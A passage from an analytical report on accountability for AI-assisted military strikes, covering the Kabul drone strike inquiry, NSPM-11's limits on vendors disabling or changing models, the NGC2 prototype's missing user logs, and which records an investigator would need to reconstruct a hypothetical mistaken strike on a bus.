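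The official answer also doesn't guarantee that anyone faces consequences. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted the mistake, and an Air Force inquiry blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of law. Senior commanders recommended no punishment, and the defence secretary agreed. That decision may have been right for each individual, but it shows that a failure can be nobody's personal fault even when the chain of command is clear.

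Thompson wanted to judge officials by what they had contributed and what they could reasonably have known, rather than blame the person at the top or blame everyone equally. In the bus case, the person who received the recommendation to raise the threshold would be judged more severely than the officer who never heard of it. This approach requires much more evidence than the official answer, because investigators have to know who received what information, and when.

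The accountability section of NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. It doesn't address failures in systems built by many vendors. It also doesn't mention mistaken strikes, although other military rules cover those.

### What happens when vendors can't touch their own models

NSPM-11's ban on unapproved changes also covers switching a model off. The White House orders national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that US forces depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The order followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials feared that a supplier might interfere during an operation.

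The scope of the ban is uncertain. Its final words, on prior government approval, could apply only to modifying a system, in which case a company could not keep the ability to switch one off even if the government agreed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) applies the approval condition to disabling, degrading and modifying. It also omits "materially", so it would cover even a trivial update. The memorandum includes that word, so somebody has to decide whether a new prompt or threshold is a material change, but it provides no test.

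The order rules out unannounced updates, but it could also delay a repair. If the vendor discovers the problem with buses, it has to inform the government and wait while the faulty version stays in use. The memorandum neither expressly requires vendors to report faults nor sets a deadline for the government to respond. A contract could do both, and could let the government suspend the module within minutes of a warning.

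Companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies can lose their contracts, including work as subcontractors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets this as a ban on "kill switches", with termination as the last resort. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The policies also require reliable AI, so an agency could arguably drop a vendor whose models kept making serious errors. Dropping the vendor would protect future operations but would not compensate the bus passengers, and the memorandum gives nobody a right to sue.

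Government approval also shifts some of the blame to the government. After the strike, the vendor can reply that officials knew about the new version and accepted it. That reply would work well politically but might not be a good legal defence. Approving "version 4.2" without examining how it recognises vehicles is similar to ordering a stock helicopter by model number, which under *Boyle* is too little to protect the manufacturer.

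### The Army prototype that didn't log its users

Contracts and approvals show who was supposed to do what, but investigators need records from the system itself to find out what people actually did. An early version of NGC2 lacked some of the most basic records.

On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, warned about it in an internal memo. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) reports that any authorised user could open all applications and data, whatever their clearance or need. The system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment. Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the system as "very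 high risk" because an enemy could probably gain lasting access without detection.

Chiulli also suspected that one cause was "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight or a proper process, according to the memo quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Anduril had boasted of getting a prototype working in a field test eight weeks after winning the contract.

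The Army and the companies played down the findings. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said normal development had already resolved the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, told Stone that the developers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks. He thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

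These replies are plausible, and a prototype is the right place to find such faults. But Palantir's answer also illustrates the problem of many hands, because a company can truthfully defend its own part without explaining the risk in the whole system. Palantir's platform may well have been sound, but the memo also criticised the applications that other companies had added and users' access to all of them.

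By the summer of 2026 the Army had a stricter process. Officials told Axios that every application went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before entering the operational environment. During recent tests, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. This improves security, but it also creates another kind of change to record, because isolating a module during an operation changes the system while officers are using it.

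If the bus strike had happened on the 2025 prototype, investigators could not have used an activity log to find out who had opened the test report or seen the target list. They would have had to rely on interviews, emails and whatever records each vendor had chosen to keep. There is no public evidence that NGC2 now records enough to reconstruct an AI recommendation. A security log may show that an officer signed in at 18:02 and opened the targeting application, but not which score was on the screen or which version of the classifier produced it.

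### The records an investigator would need

Existing rules already cover part of what is needed to reconstruct a single AI-assisted strike, though none was written specifically for that purpose. The US government's standard catalogue of security controls, which the Pentagon has long applied to its networks, calls for a documented baseline configuration, approval of changes to it, and logs that identify users and events. One of the AI principles that Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons also calls for auditable methods, data sources and documentation.

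| Record | What it could settle about the bus | What current public rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of all five modules | Whether this was the classifier that the integrator had tested | A documented baseline, but not clearly a working copy of each old model |
| Thresholds, other settings and prompts | Whether the threshold was still 0.9, and who could have changed it | Control of configuration changes, though it is unclear whether every prompt counts |
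| Inputs and outputs of each module | Whether the classifier misread a clear image or received a poor one | Monitoring of AI in use, but not clearly a copy of each input and output |
| What the officer saw and did | Whether the screen showed a warning, and how long the officer had | Logs of user activity, but not clearly of the display itself |
| Who authorised the swap | Who accepted the new classifier, and on what evidence | Approval of configuration changes, and government approval of vendors' material changes |
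| Warnings and test results | Who knew about the weakness in rain | Test documentation, but no clear duty to record that the officer received it |

The September 2026 software rules, which Harper reported on, require monitoring, but a team could comply with weekly averages, which would not help anyone investigate a single strike. NSPM-11 doesn't expressly require activity logs or version histories either. It defines "AI incident response" to include analysing malfunctions and recovering from them, but none of its orders uses the term. But the White House asked officials to issue a policy on AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, by early September. That policy or the classified annex could fill some of the gaps.

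Storage is a small obstacle for a headquarters system. If each of three daily shifts handles 1,000 tracks, and the system keeps 200 kilobytes of images and data per track, a year's records take up about 220 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Continuous video would need far more space, and a tablet with a poor connection would have to store its records until it could send them. Secrecy is a stronger objection to keeping records, because an enemy who stole them would learn which vehicles the classifier fails to recognise. That risk justifies restricting access and setting a date for deletion, but not doing without the records.

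Modular design can make it easier to record what each module did. Every module sends its results through a defined interface, so the integrator can save the messages there without seeing the vendor's code. The interface standard could require each message to carry a model version, a shared track number and the time. Investigators could then trace the records of the bus from the radar to the officer's screen, even if five companies built the modules. In a closed system, they might depend on the prime contractor to explain what happened inside.

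Message logs still don't show how another model would have behaved. The inquiry could find the score the old classifier would have given the bus, 0.71, only because somebody had kept the original image and a working copy of the classifier. With a language model, investigators also need the answer the officer received, because running the prompt again may produce a different one.

The vendors, the integrator and the programme office each have a reason to keep the records that help them and discard the rest. An office outside the programme should therefore hold a complete copy of the records, and it should have enough technical staff to replay the strike and the legal authority to question the companies.
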